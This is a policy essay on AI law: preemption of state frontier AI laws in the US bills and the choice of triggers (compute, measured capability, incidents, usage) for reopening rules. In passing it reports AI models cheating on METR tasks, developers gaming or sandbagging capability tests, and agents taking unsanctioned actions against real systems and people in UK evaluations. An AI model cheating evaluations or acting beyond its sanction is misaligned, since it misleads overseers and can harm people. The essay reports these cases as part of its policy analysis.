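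The two-period example shows when missing standards justify a delay. The rule normally costs 30 per period and has a 40 percent chance of preventing 100 of damage in each period. Suppose missing standards raise its cost in the first period only. If the legislature will learn how severe the harm is whether or not the rule is in force, waiting is better once the first-period cost exceeds 40. If it can learn this only while the rule is in force, waiting is better only once that cost exceeds 58, almost twice the normal amount.

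The EU's high-risk duties probably fall between these cases. Journalists and researchers will discover some harms without these duties, but the required documentation and monitoring would reveal others. The Commission's savings estimate covers the whole package and doesn't isolate the extra expense of complying without standards, so it can't settle whether the delay was worthwhile.

The EU's delay looks more like flexibility, since the duties remain in the law and have a fixed start date. Colorado comes closer to abandoning a rule before testing it, although because of the court order, the original law might not have produced evidence soon even if the legislature had kept it. Either government could have learned more by postponing the expensive duties but still requiring companies to report basic information about their systems on the original date.

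## US proposals to preempt state AI laws

Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several ways to override state AI laws, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The proposals differ in which state laws they would displace, how long they would displace them, and what federal duties they would place on companies in return.

### From a ten-year freeze to executive action

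The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use.

Supporters then offered a compromise that cut the term to five years and exempted some state laws, such as those on child safety, unless those laws placed an undue burden on AI. The deal failed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. Halving the term had not addressed a major objection, which was that states would lose much of their power over AI while companies took on no new federal duties.

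President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order could not cancel state laws itself, because a president needs authority from Congress to do that. It also directed officials to draft legislation, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework calling on Congress to override burdensome state laws.

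The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, but courts don't have to accept that interpretation.

These measures are much easier to reverse than a statute. The next president could revoke the order in a day, and a later commission could withdraw the statement. That limits the harm from a mistake, but it also means companies can't rely on the measures. A developer that stopped complying with a state law because of the order could still face penalties if the state won in court.

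### A draft law that would end after three years

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would impose federal duties on companies in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call reports that the preemption had already brought Trahan significant pushback, and the House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

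The federal duties would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with over $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with over $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed auditor to examine them every six months.

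The federal audits would go further than the ones Illinois requires. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, even if it is weak. A federal auditor would also judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center, compared with its current $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

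In return, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, and their laws on how people use AI after its release.

Nobody is sure how many state laws that phrase covers. Trahan's office names the three frontier laws, a California law that requires summaries of training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to apply the phrase to more laws than these, because they tend to consider what a state law does, not only how it is worded. His example is a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate in that way.

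By the same reasoning, a chatbot law might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of Texas's AI law and the law Colorado passed in May 2026 to replace its first one. Colorado could therefore lose a second AI law before learning whether it works.

### The day after the draft law expires

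Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published two summaries, the questions and answers above and a *Section-by-Section Summary*, and both mention an expiry date only for the preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit duties would also end after three years.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) confirms this. Section 111 (transparency), section 112 (audits) and section 121 (preemption) would each lapse three years after enactment unless Congress reauthorized them. The section that establishes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also end then. Suppose the draft had become law on January 1, 2027:

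| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Preemption begins, and developers must publish a report with each new model |
| June 30, 2027 | Deadline for the center to set up a channel for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for safety frameworks and for hiring auditors; the center's first yearly advice to Congress is due |
| January 1, 2029 | Second yearly advice is due |
| January 1, 2030 | Preemption, transparency duties, audit duties and the center all end |

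The state laws would stop applying a year before the main federal duties had to begin. During 2027, a large developer would not have to publish a safety framework under federal or state law. The federal framework duty would then last only two years.

On January 2, 2030, federal law would stop requiring developers to have a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents or undergo audits. The draft's whistleblower protection has no expiry date, but it would cover less after that date because it applies only to people who report violations of federal law. Developers could also discard audit records and redacted material early, because the draft's requirement to keep them for five years is in sections that expire after three.

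The government could still punish earlier violations, because a general federal statute preserves penalties already incurred under a temporary law. But prosecutors might struggle to prove those violations without the records.

The preemption section doesn't specify what would happen to the blocked state laws after it expires, but they would probably take effect again without a new vote. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a Louisiana insolvency law suspended by a federal bankruptcy act applied again once Congress repealed the act, and that Louisiana did not need to re-enact it. This is less certain for laws states passed during the three years, since the draft would forbid states even to "establish" such laws.

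If the frontier laws revived, developers would face rules from 2025 and 2026 that the states had not been able to update. The audits Illinois plans to begin in 2028 could be due immediately. Developers would have some practice by then, but no auditor would have to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

This default is unusual because expiry would return companies to three state laws, and possibly more by then, instead of freeing them from regulation. Companies would therefore have a reason to seek a new federal law.

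But Congress could renew the three sections separately, and companies would benefit most if it renewed only the preemption. It could do that by changing one date in a spending bill, as it repeatedly did for the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Developers would then have no federal or state frontier duties. A single sentence could prevent this by ending the preemption whenever the transparency or audit duties end.

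### What the yearly advice could change

From January 1, 2028, the center's director would have to advise Congress each year on updating the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The director would also report gaps in the center's legal powers. The advice would take effect only if Congress passed a new law.

Trahan's office writes that the Secretary of Commerce could update key definitions by rule. The draft gives the secretary a narrower power to set criteria for when a change to a model or a safety framework is big enough to trigger new disclosures. It also includes a general power to write necessary regulations, but a court would probably not let an agency use that to replace a number Congress wrote into the statute. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with half the computation, the director could warn Congress but could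 not extend the duties to those models.

The timing also limits how useful the advice would be to Congress. In the example above, the first advice would be due on the same day as the first safety frameworks, so the director would have little to assess. The third would be due on the day the whole system ended, too late to inform the decision on renewal. Only the second, due a year before expiry, could give Congress much evidence in time, because it could draw on about a year of frameworks and audits.

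### The FRONTIER Act and its permanent preemption

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would displace fewer state laws than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own agencies.

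The word "new" could mean either obligations that states add after the Act passes or any that go beyond the Act. The sponsors intend the preemption to cover existing laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the preemption's targets.

This largely meets Bullock's objection to the June draft. He had written that it would be a reasonable compromise to replace the state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones and leave the rest alone. The sponsors narrowed the preemption in section 9(b) but also made it permanent, as no part of the Act has an end date.

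| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Most laws that restrict AI | Laws specifically regulating model development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Term | Ten years, then five in the compromise | Three years | No end date |
| Federal duties in exchange | None | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, audits | Similar duties, with the strictest reviews only for the largest developers |
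| Review duties | None | Yearly advice to Congress from 2028 | Yearly review of the framework rules, and review of coverage thresholds every two years |
| Default at expiry | States may regulate again | Federal duties end and state laws probably revive | None, since the law stays until Congress changes it |

Because the Act would be permanent, who can update it matters more. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, so officials could make the duties stricter without waiting for Congress. Neither the June draft's advice to Congress nor California's yearly recommendations would give officials that power.

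The coverage thresholds are less flexible, because the Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years but could only raise them. The Act's main duties would apply only to developers with a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer would need a safety framework and a yearly audit only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. An auditor would judge whether its precautions were adequate only if its revenue exceeded $5 billion and that spending reached $10 billion.

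Raising the thresholds makes sense if ordinary models start using more computation without becoming dangerous. But developers also find ways to get more capability from less computation, as Winter and Bullock's example of DeepSeek illustrates. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 calculations, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the Act. States could not fill the gap either, because the preemption protects all AI developers, including those too small to have any federal duties.

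Only Congress could close this gap. If it had a 10 percent chance of doing so each year, the gap would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting more than ten years. Congress could reduce the gap by letting the Under Secretary raise or lower the thresholds, or by preempting state duties only for developers that the federal duties cover.

The same bill sets short time limits on its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The sponsors evidently thought that a restriction on a company should end unless officials can keep justifying it, but they did not apply that test to the restriction on states.

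### The case for one federal standard

In a joint op-ed quoted by DLA Piper, Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so protection should not depend on where someone lives. Their other main argument is the cost of compliance, because a company that sells the same model everywhere has to track and follow every state's rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that supporters think consistent national standards would support innovation and reduce fragmentation. In a draft statute, the policy writer Dean Ball adds that a patchwork of state rules hurts start-ups and open-source developers most.

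Preempting the three states' frontier laws would save companies little at first, because the requirements are already nearly identical and the most demanding ones apply only to large companies. A federal law would mainly prevent the states from diverging later, and how much that is worth depends on what they would otherwise have done.

The sponsors' concern about the burden on start-ups is most convincing for California's training-data law, which applies to developers of any size. The June draft would have preempted that law, but the FRONTIER Act probably would not, because summaries of training data have little to do with catastrophic risk.

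Bullock makes a better argument, which is that the federal government would regulate AI more competently than the states. Illinois's law doesn't explicitly let officials write detailed rules for its audits, and companies will choose and pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding. xAI complied with California's law by publishing a safety framework that he calls "barebones." The Commerce Department has much more experience with complex rules, and under either federal proposal it could set minimum standards for frameworks and revoke the licenses of lax auditors.

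Bullock also thinks that without a federal law the executive branch will improvise. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The export controls were not designed for AI, and there was no formal process for contesting the decision. The FRONTIER Act would instead make emergency orders subject to hearings, deadlines and court review.

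Critics can answer that the department may be unwilling to act even if it is capable. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, but replies that the legal powers would at least exist if the government later decided to use them. That reply works for the FRONTIER Act, but much less well for the June draft, because the draft's powers would expire after three years. The Cato Institute similarly criticizes the draft for building substantial systems of governance only to unwind them soon afterwards. Skilled engineers might also hesitate to join an agency that would last only three years.

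Federal competence is a reason to create federal duties, but not to remove state ones, since Congress could license auditors and leave SB 53 in force. Preemption is mostly a concession to win the votes needed to pass the federal duties, and how much to concede depends on how useful the state laws would become.

### State experiments and an inactive Congress

All three state frontier laws took their final form after the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025. If the moratorium had passed, Congress would have had much less state law to draw on. Bullock notes that some of the June draft's transparency provisions repeat California's almost word for word. The draft's audit requirements follow Illinois's law in requiring outside scrutiny, but add a licensing system.

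The states have also given Congress different reporting deadlines to choose from. California allows 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The June draft used California's deadline, and the FRONTIER Act uses 72 hours, though that doesn't prove the shorter deadline works better.

Supporters of preemption can reply that state laws on how developers build models are poor experiments. Such a law affects the product everywhere, so there are no unaffected states to compare it with. Three nearly identical laws would also produce little evidence about which approach is best. States can learn more from different rules on how schools or employers use AI, and both federal proposals would mostly still allow such rules.

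This is a good reply to the claim that fifty legislatures will discover the best safety framework. It is weaker against Bullock's main concern, that preemption would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. As AI becomes more capable, he expects states to pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. These laws would be valuable because they would let states act when Congress does not, even if nobody could measure the results precisely.

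He fears that Congress would pass a framework suited to 2026 and then leave it alone while the risks grew. Trahan's office responded that the June draft's three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. A deadline gives supporters of a stronger law some leverage, because companies would want to avoid a return to state rules. But when the internet tax and spaceflight freezes were due to expire, Congress mostly changed the date, and it could do the same here.

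The FRONTIER Act would give Congress no deadline. Its supporters can point out that officials could keep improving the framework rules even if Congress did nothing, and that a permanent system would be more stable for companies and auditors. They can also hope that public pressure would push Congress to act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Congress has passed almost nothing on AI while the public has held this view.

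Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "only the first step," according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If the bill became law, only Congress could take further steps on risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting that went beyond officials' powers.

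### A federal floor as an alternative

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both block state rules in the areas they cover, even rules stricter than the federal ones. Neither uses floor preemption, which would leave stricter state rules in place.

A floor would make the duration of a federal law less important. If federal rules became too weak and Congress did nothing, states could add to them without waiting for them to expire. A floor would also reduce the harm from a coverage threshold that officials can't lower, if states could regulate models below that threshold.

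If federal rules were only a floor, developers would lose the uniform rules that most supporters of preemption want. The strictest state could again set the standard for the whole country. Courts would also have to decide which state rules count as stricter. That is simple for a reporting deadline, but harder for audits, since a state might require a different kind that is tougher in some ways and easier in others. A floor also helps only when federal rules are too weak. If they were too strict or aimed at the wrong risk, states could not relax them, and companies would still have to wait for Congress to act.

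## Which signals could reopen a rule in time

Neither the June 2026 draft nor the FRONTIER Act would reopen preemption in response to a change in AI itself. A legislature could instead choose a trigger, and the main candidates are a calendar date, the computation used to train a model, a model's measured capability, incidents, and the extent of AI use. Any trigger has to come early enough for officials to change the law before the danger arrives, so the right setting depends on how fast AI is improving.

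### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests an AI model on the same tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can run.

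METR (2026) estimated in January that the longest time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. By October, its estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that they are also "getting harder to measure".

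Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in growth over the life of a law. Over a three-year term, a seven-month doubling time gives about 35-fold growth and a four-month one gives 512-fold. The range implied by METR's confidence interval alone runs from about 120-fold to about 1,500-fold.

Experts have trouble predicting AI progress even one year ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. A bill that relied on her January forecast might have needed amending before it passed.

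### Setting the trigger below the level of concern

If C is the level of capability that worries legislators, L the response lag and D the doubling time, the trigger has to sit at or below:

T = C / 2^(L/D)

Suppose a legislature wants new rules in force before AI models can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If changing the law takes 12 months and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that length will double three times while the legislature works. The trigger for reopening the rules therefore has to be set at 20 hours, one eighth of 160.

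If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the 20-hour trigger will go off nine months earlier than necessary. The opposite mistake is worse. If a legislature assumes seven months and sets the trigger at 49 hours, but the horizon actually doubles every four months, the new law will arrive about five months late.

The lag must also include the time it takes to get a measurement. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it can publish the result significantly later. If testing and publication take two months, the trigger in this example drops from 20 hours to 14.

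No trigger setting can make up for a very slow response. The FAA estimated that it would need about five years to write its spaceflight safety rules. With a lag that long and a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be set at a task that takes a person 18 seconds.

### A calendar date

If a rule reopens on a set date, everyone knows the date in advance, no company can conceal it, and nobody has to measure anything. Companies can only lobby to move it, as the spaceflight industry did. But the date isn't tied to what AI systems can do, so it may arrive when nothing important has changed, or long after something has.

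If a danger appears at a random point in a three-year review cycle, the legislature will wait 18 months on average for the next review. If changing the law takes another 12 months, the total delay is 30 months, in which a measure that doubles every four months grows about 180-fold. Yearly reviews would reduce that growth to about 23-fold, though a review as early as the EU's first one may find little evidence. A scheduled review is most useful as a backstop, because it still happens if every other signal fails.

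### Training computation

The amount of computation used to train a model is the earliest signal, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But regulators mostly have to rely on the figures developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent way to check them.

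Cloud companies could help, since their billing records already show who is using large numbers of chips. Software has also identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own calculations could take up to four years to develop and another four to become common. In the meantime, a developer could stay under a threshold by splitting its training among several cloud companies or by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs).

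A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a rate that would multiply it by 64 in three years. A threshold that first covered only a few exceptional models will eventually cover many ordinary ones.

It can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep learning to achieve more with fewer resources. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model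 could score 75 percent at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

These are the costs of running a model, not training it, but their decline still weakens computation thresholds. The cost of achieving a given score fell about six times faster than the price of computation, so cheaper chips explain only part of the decline. Much of the rest probably comes from smaller and more efficient models, which usually take less computation to train. Low running costs also let people run a model for longer, or run many copies at once, to get results that once required a larger model.

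Even if the computation needed to train a model with a certain dangerous ability fell much more slowly, by a factor of three a year, a model that required 10^26 calculations at the start of a three-year term would require about 4 × 10^24 at the end. That is below the thresholds in both the EU AI Act and the federal bills.

Other measures of price give a much smaller decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted posted prices for more than 3,000 models fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text while they reason. Zhu's estimate also changed considerably when he left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. A legislature should therefore not write any of these rates into a formula that lowers the threshold automatically.

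*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises policymakers to keep the ability to replace the metric as well as update the number. The ability to replace the metric probably matters more here. Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, as some researchers recommend, would spare more ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones that need little computation, and lowering it would do the reverse.

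### Measured capability

A capability test measures something closer to what legislators worry about, but it can't be run until a model exists. Developers get the results first. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and it doesn't test every model.

The results are also imprecise. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Nobody could have said whether the model had passed a 20-hour trigger. At a four-month doubling time, that interval covers almost 15 months of progress, longer than the legislature's response lag.

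The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trigger based on the growth rate would avoid much of this error, but legislators couldn't use it to judge how close they are to the danger.

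Even if AI time horizons have grown steadily, past doublings may be a poor guide to how soon the next ones will come. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A test can also cause a false alarm if models do better on it than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. But some dangers, such as cyberattacks, may depend on the kind of well-defined task that benchmarks measure, so a legislature shouldn't discount every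 benchmark result by these ratios.

A test will miss any danger it doesn't cover. METR's main tasks, for example, measure little of what models can do in biology. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A trigger that relied on coding tasks would not detect when models get better at the kind of judgment this work requires.

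Developers can raise their scores without making their models more capable in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, so training on similar tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Models can also cheat. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes. If a high score brought new duties, developers would have a reason to seek low scores instead. They could test a model with poor tools or a small budget and report that it had failed.

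### Anthropic's acceleration and the redacted evidence

Some of the most important measurements never become public. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

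Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's rough guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

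A trigger based on training computation might well have missed this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. A trigger that counted only public models might have missed it too, since *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased Anthropic models.

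Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, and the agreement let METR disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. But outsiders can't use that material to judge whether the true figure is closer to 1.1 or 2.9.

The case also shows what can happen when a company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)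 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, not on observations. If the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, the announcement came almost four months late. At a four-month doubling time, this delay would use up nearly one of the three doublings that a 12-month response lag allows for.

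### Incidents

Incidents are the most persuasive evidence because they show that something has gone wrong, but they usually come last. The spaceflight law's accident trigger, for example, could not operate until someone had been hurt or nearly hurt.

The people who know about an incident often have reasons not to report it, and the law may not require them to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU AI Act, which found that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and neither requires companies to report near misses. A company could therefore treat one large problem as many small ones and report none of them.

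Near misses during testing could give a much earlier warning. Schwab and colleagues also describe evaluations in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A trigger that included these events could reopen a rule before the public is harmed.

Incident counts can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but the 55 percent rise might reflect wider use or more press coverage. If use doubled over the same period, incidents would have fallen relative to use.

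Severe incidents are rare enough that chance also affects whether a rule is reopened. Suppose a law reopens a rule after five severe incidents in a year, and incidents occur independently. If the usual rate is three a year, chance alone will reopen the rule in about 18 percent of years. If the danger doubles and the rate rises to six, the count will still fall short of five in about 29 percent of years.

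### Extent of use

Usage data can show how many people a fault would affect and how close a product is to becoming too popular to restrict. Capability tests and incident reports don't give this warning of lock-in. Usage may also grow more slowly than capability. If it doubles once a year and a response takes 12 months, the trigger can be set at half the level of concern.

AI companies hold most of the data on AI use, so outsiders have to rely on surveys and samples. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, and that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The agent figure is an upper bound. A law would also have to define what it counts, because a company with one customer and 10,000 agents could report a single user. Nobody has a full count of the models that people download and run on their own computers.

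A trigger based on wide use would reopen a rule needlessly if the product were harmless, as most popular software is. It would also fail to reopen the rule if a few people used a rare system to do great damage. This trigger suits consumer products such as chatbots or prescription systems much better than the risk of a catastrophic attack.

| Trigger | Earliest warning | Who holds the data | Typical false alarm | Typical silence |
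|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Known when the law passes | Everyone | The date comes before there is new evidence | A danger appears just after a review |
| Training computation | Before training | Developers and cloud companies | Ordinary models pass an old threshold | An efficient model stays below it |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Developers and their evaluators | A model does well only on tests | The tests don't cover the danger |
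| Incidents | During testing, if near misses count | Developers, users and victims | Reporting improves or chance produces a cluster | Nobody reports the harm |
| Extent of use | After release | Companies that provide AI | A harmless product becomes popular | A few people misuse a rare system |

### What a trigger can set in motion

The response lag depends partly on what the law says happens when the trigger goes off. The law could order a review, end a freeze, give an agency the power to act, or put a duty into effect automatically. The next table applies the formula to the 160-hour example, with a four-month doubling time and invented but plausible lags.

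| Effect of the trigger | Response lag | Latest safe setting |
|---|---|---|
| A review, followed by a new law | 18 months | 7 hours |
| The end of a freeze, followed by new state laws | 18 months | 7 hours |
| Power for an agency to make a rule | 6 months | 57 hours |
| A duty that starts after two months' notice | 2 months | 113 hours |

A review needs a very early trigger, but a false alarm wastes only some staff time. Ending a freeze by mistake also does fairly little harm at first, because the states don't have to act. If the freeze allows it, they could cut their lag to almost nothing by passing laws in advance that take effect when the freeze ends.

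Giving an agency power to act is faster, but the agency may not use it. The FAA, for example, issued no new rules after the SpaceShipTwo crash. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the government AI evaluation bodies in their sample had been given the power to act on their findings.

An automatic duty doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to act, so its trigger can be set closest to the danger. But legislators have to write the duty before they know exactly what the danger is, and companies have to pay for it even if the alarm is false. Automatic duties therefore work best when they would be useful against many dangers, such as duties to report incidents or allow outside tests.

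A legislature can also combine signals. Suppose it has two independent triggers, each with the error rates from the incident example. If either one is enough to prompt action, the chance of missing a real danger falls from 29 percent to about 8 percent, but the chance of a false alarm rises from 18 percent to about 34 percent. That tradeoff is good if the triggers start a review, but probably bad if they impose an expensive duty.

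### Who certifies that the trigger has gone off

Someone has to decide whether a measurement is grounds for reopening a rule. Developers know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from new duties. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions.

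Outside evaluators are more independent, but they usually work on terms that the developer accepts. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR also said that it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a law that treated such a summary as certification would rely on a check that METR had not tried to make.

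A government agency could order a developer to hand over its records and still keep trade secrets confidential. Congress already has a similar power, and Mowshowitz wants it to subpoena the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The public would still have to trust the agency, but the agency would not need the developer's permission. It would need staff who understood the evidence and some protection from political pressure to ignore it.

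Even a good certifier might do nothing, so the law also needs a default. Aviation offers a useful model. Engineers use software tools to help show that aircraft software is safe, and a standard called DO-330 sets out when they must qualify a tool again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three situations:

- If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged, engineers can keep using it.
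- If only the environment has changed, the company must show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If it can't, the tool loses its qualification.
- If the tool itself has changed, the company must qualify it again, but only for the parts that an impact analysis shows the change has affected.

Even a tiny change requires requalification if it affects what the tool's results prove. A large change may not require it if it has no such effect.

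For AI, this approach would fit a sandbox waiver particularly well. Suppose a company has a waiver for a system that renews prescriptions. If it replaced the underlying model, it would have to repeat the tests the change affected before it could keep using the waiver. If it moved the system from city clinics to rural ones, it would have to show that the earlier results still applied. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar by having manufacturers define in advance which changes they may make to a medical AI system and what performance would require a new submission.

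A legislature could apply the same default to a freeze on state rules, so that the freeze would lapse after a trigger date unless an independent agency certified that the conditions that justified it still held. Companies that wanted the freeze to continue would then have a reason to share their evidence. Under the more common default, where the freeze continues until someone proves that conditions have changed, those companies benefit from withholding it.

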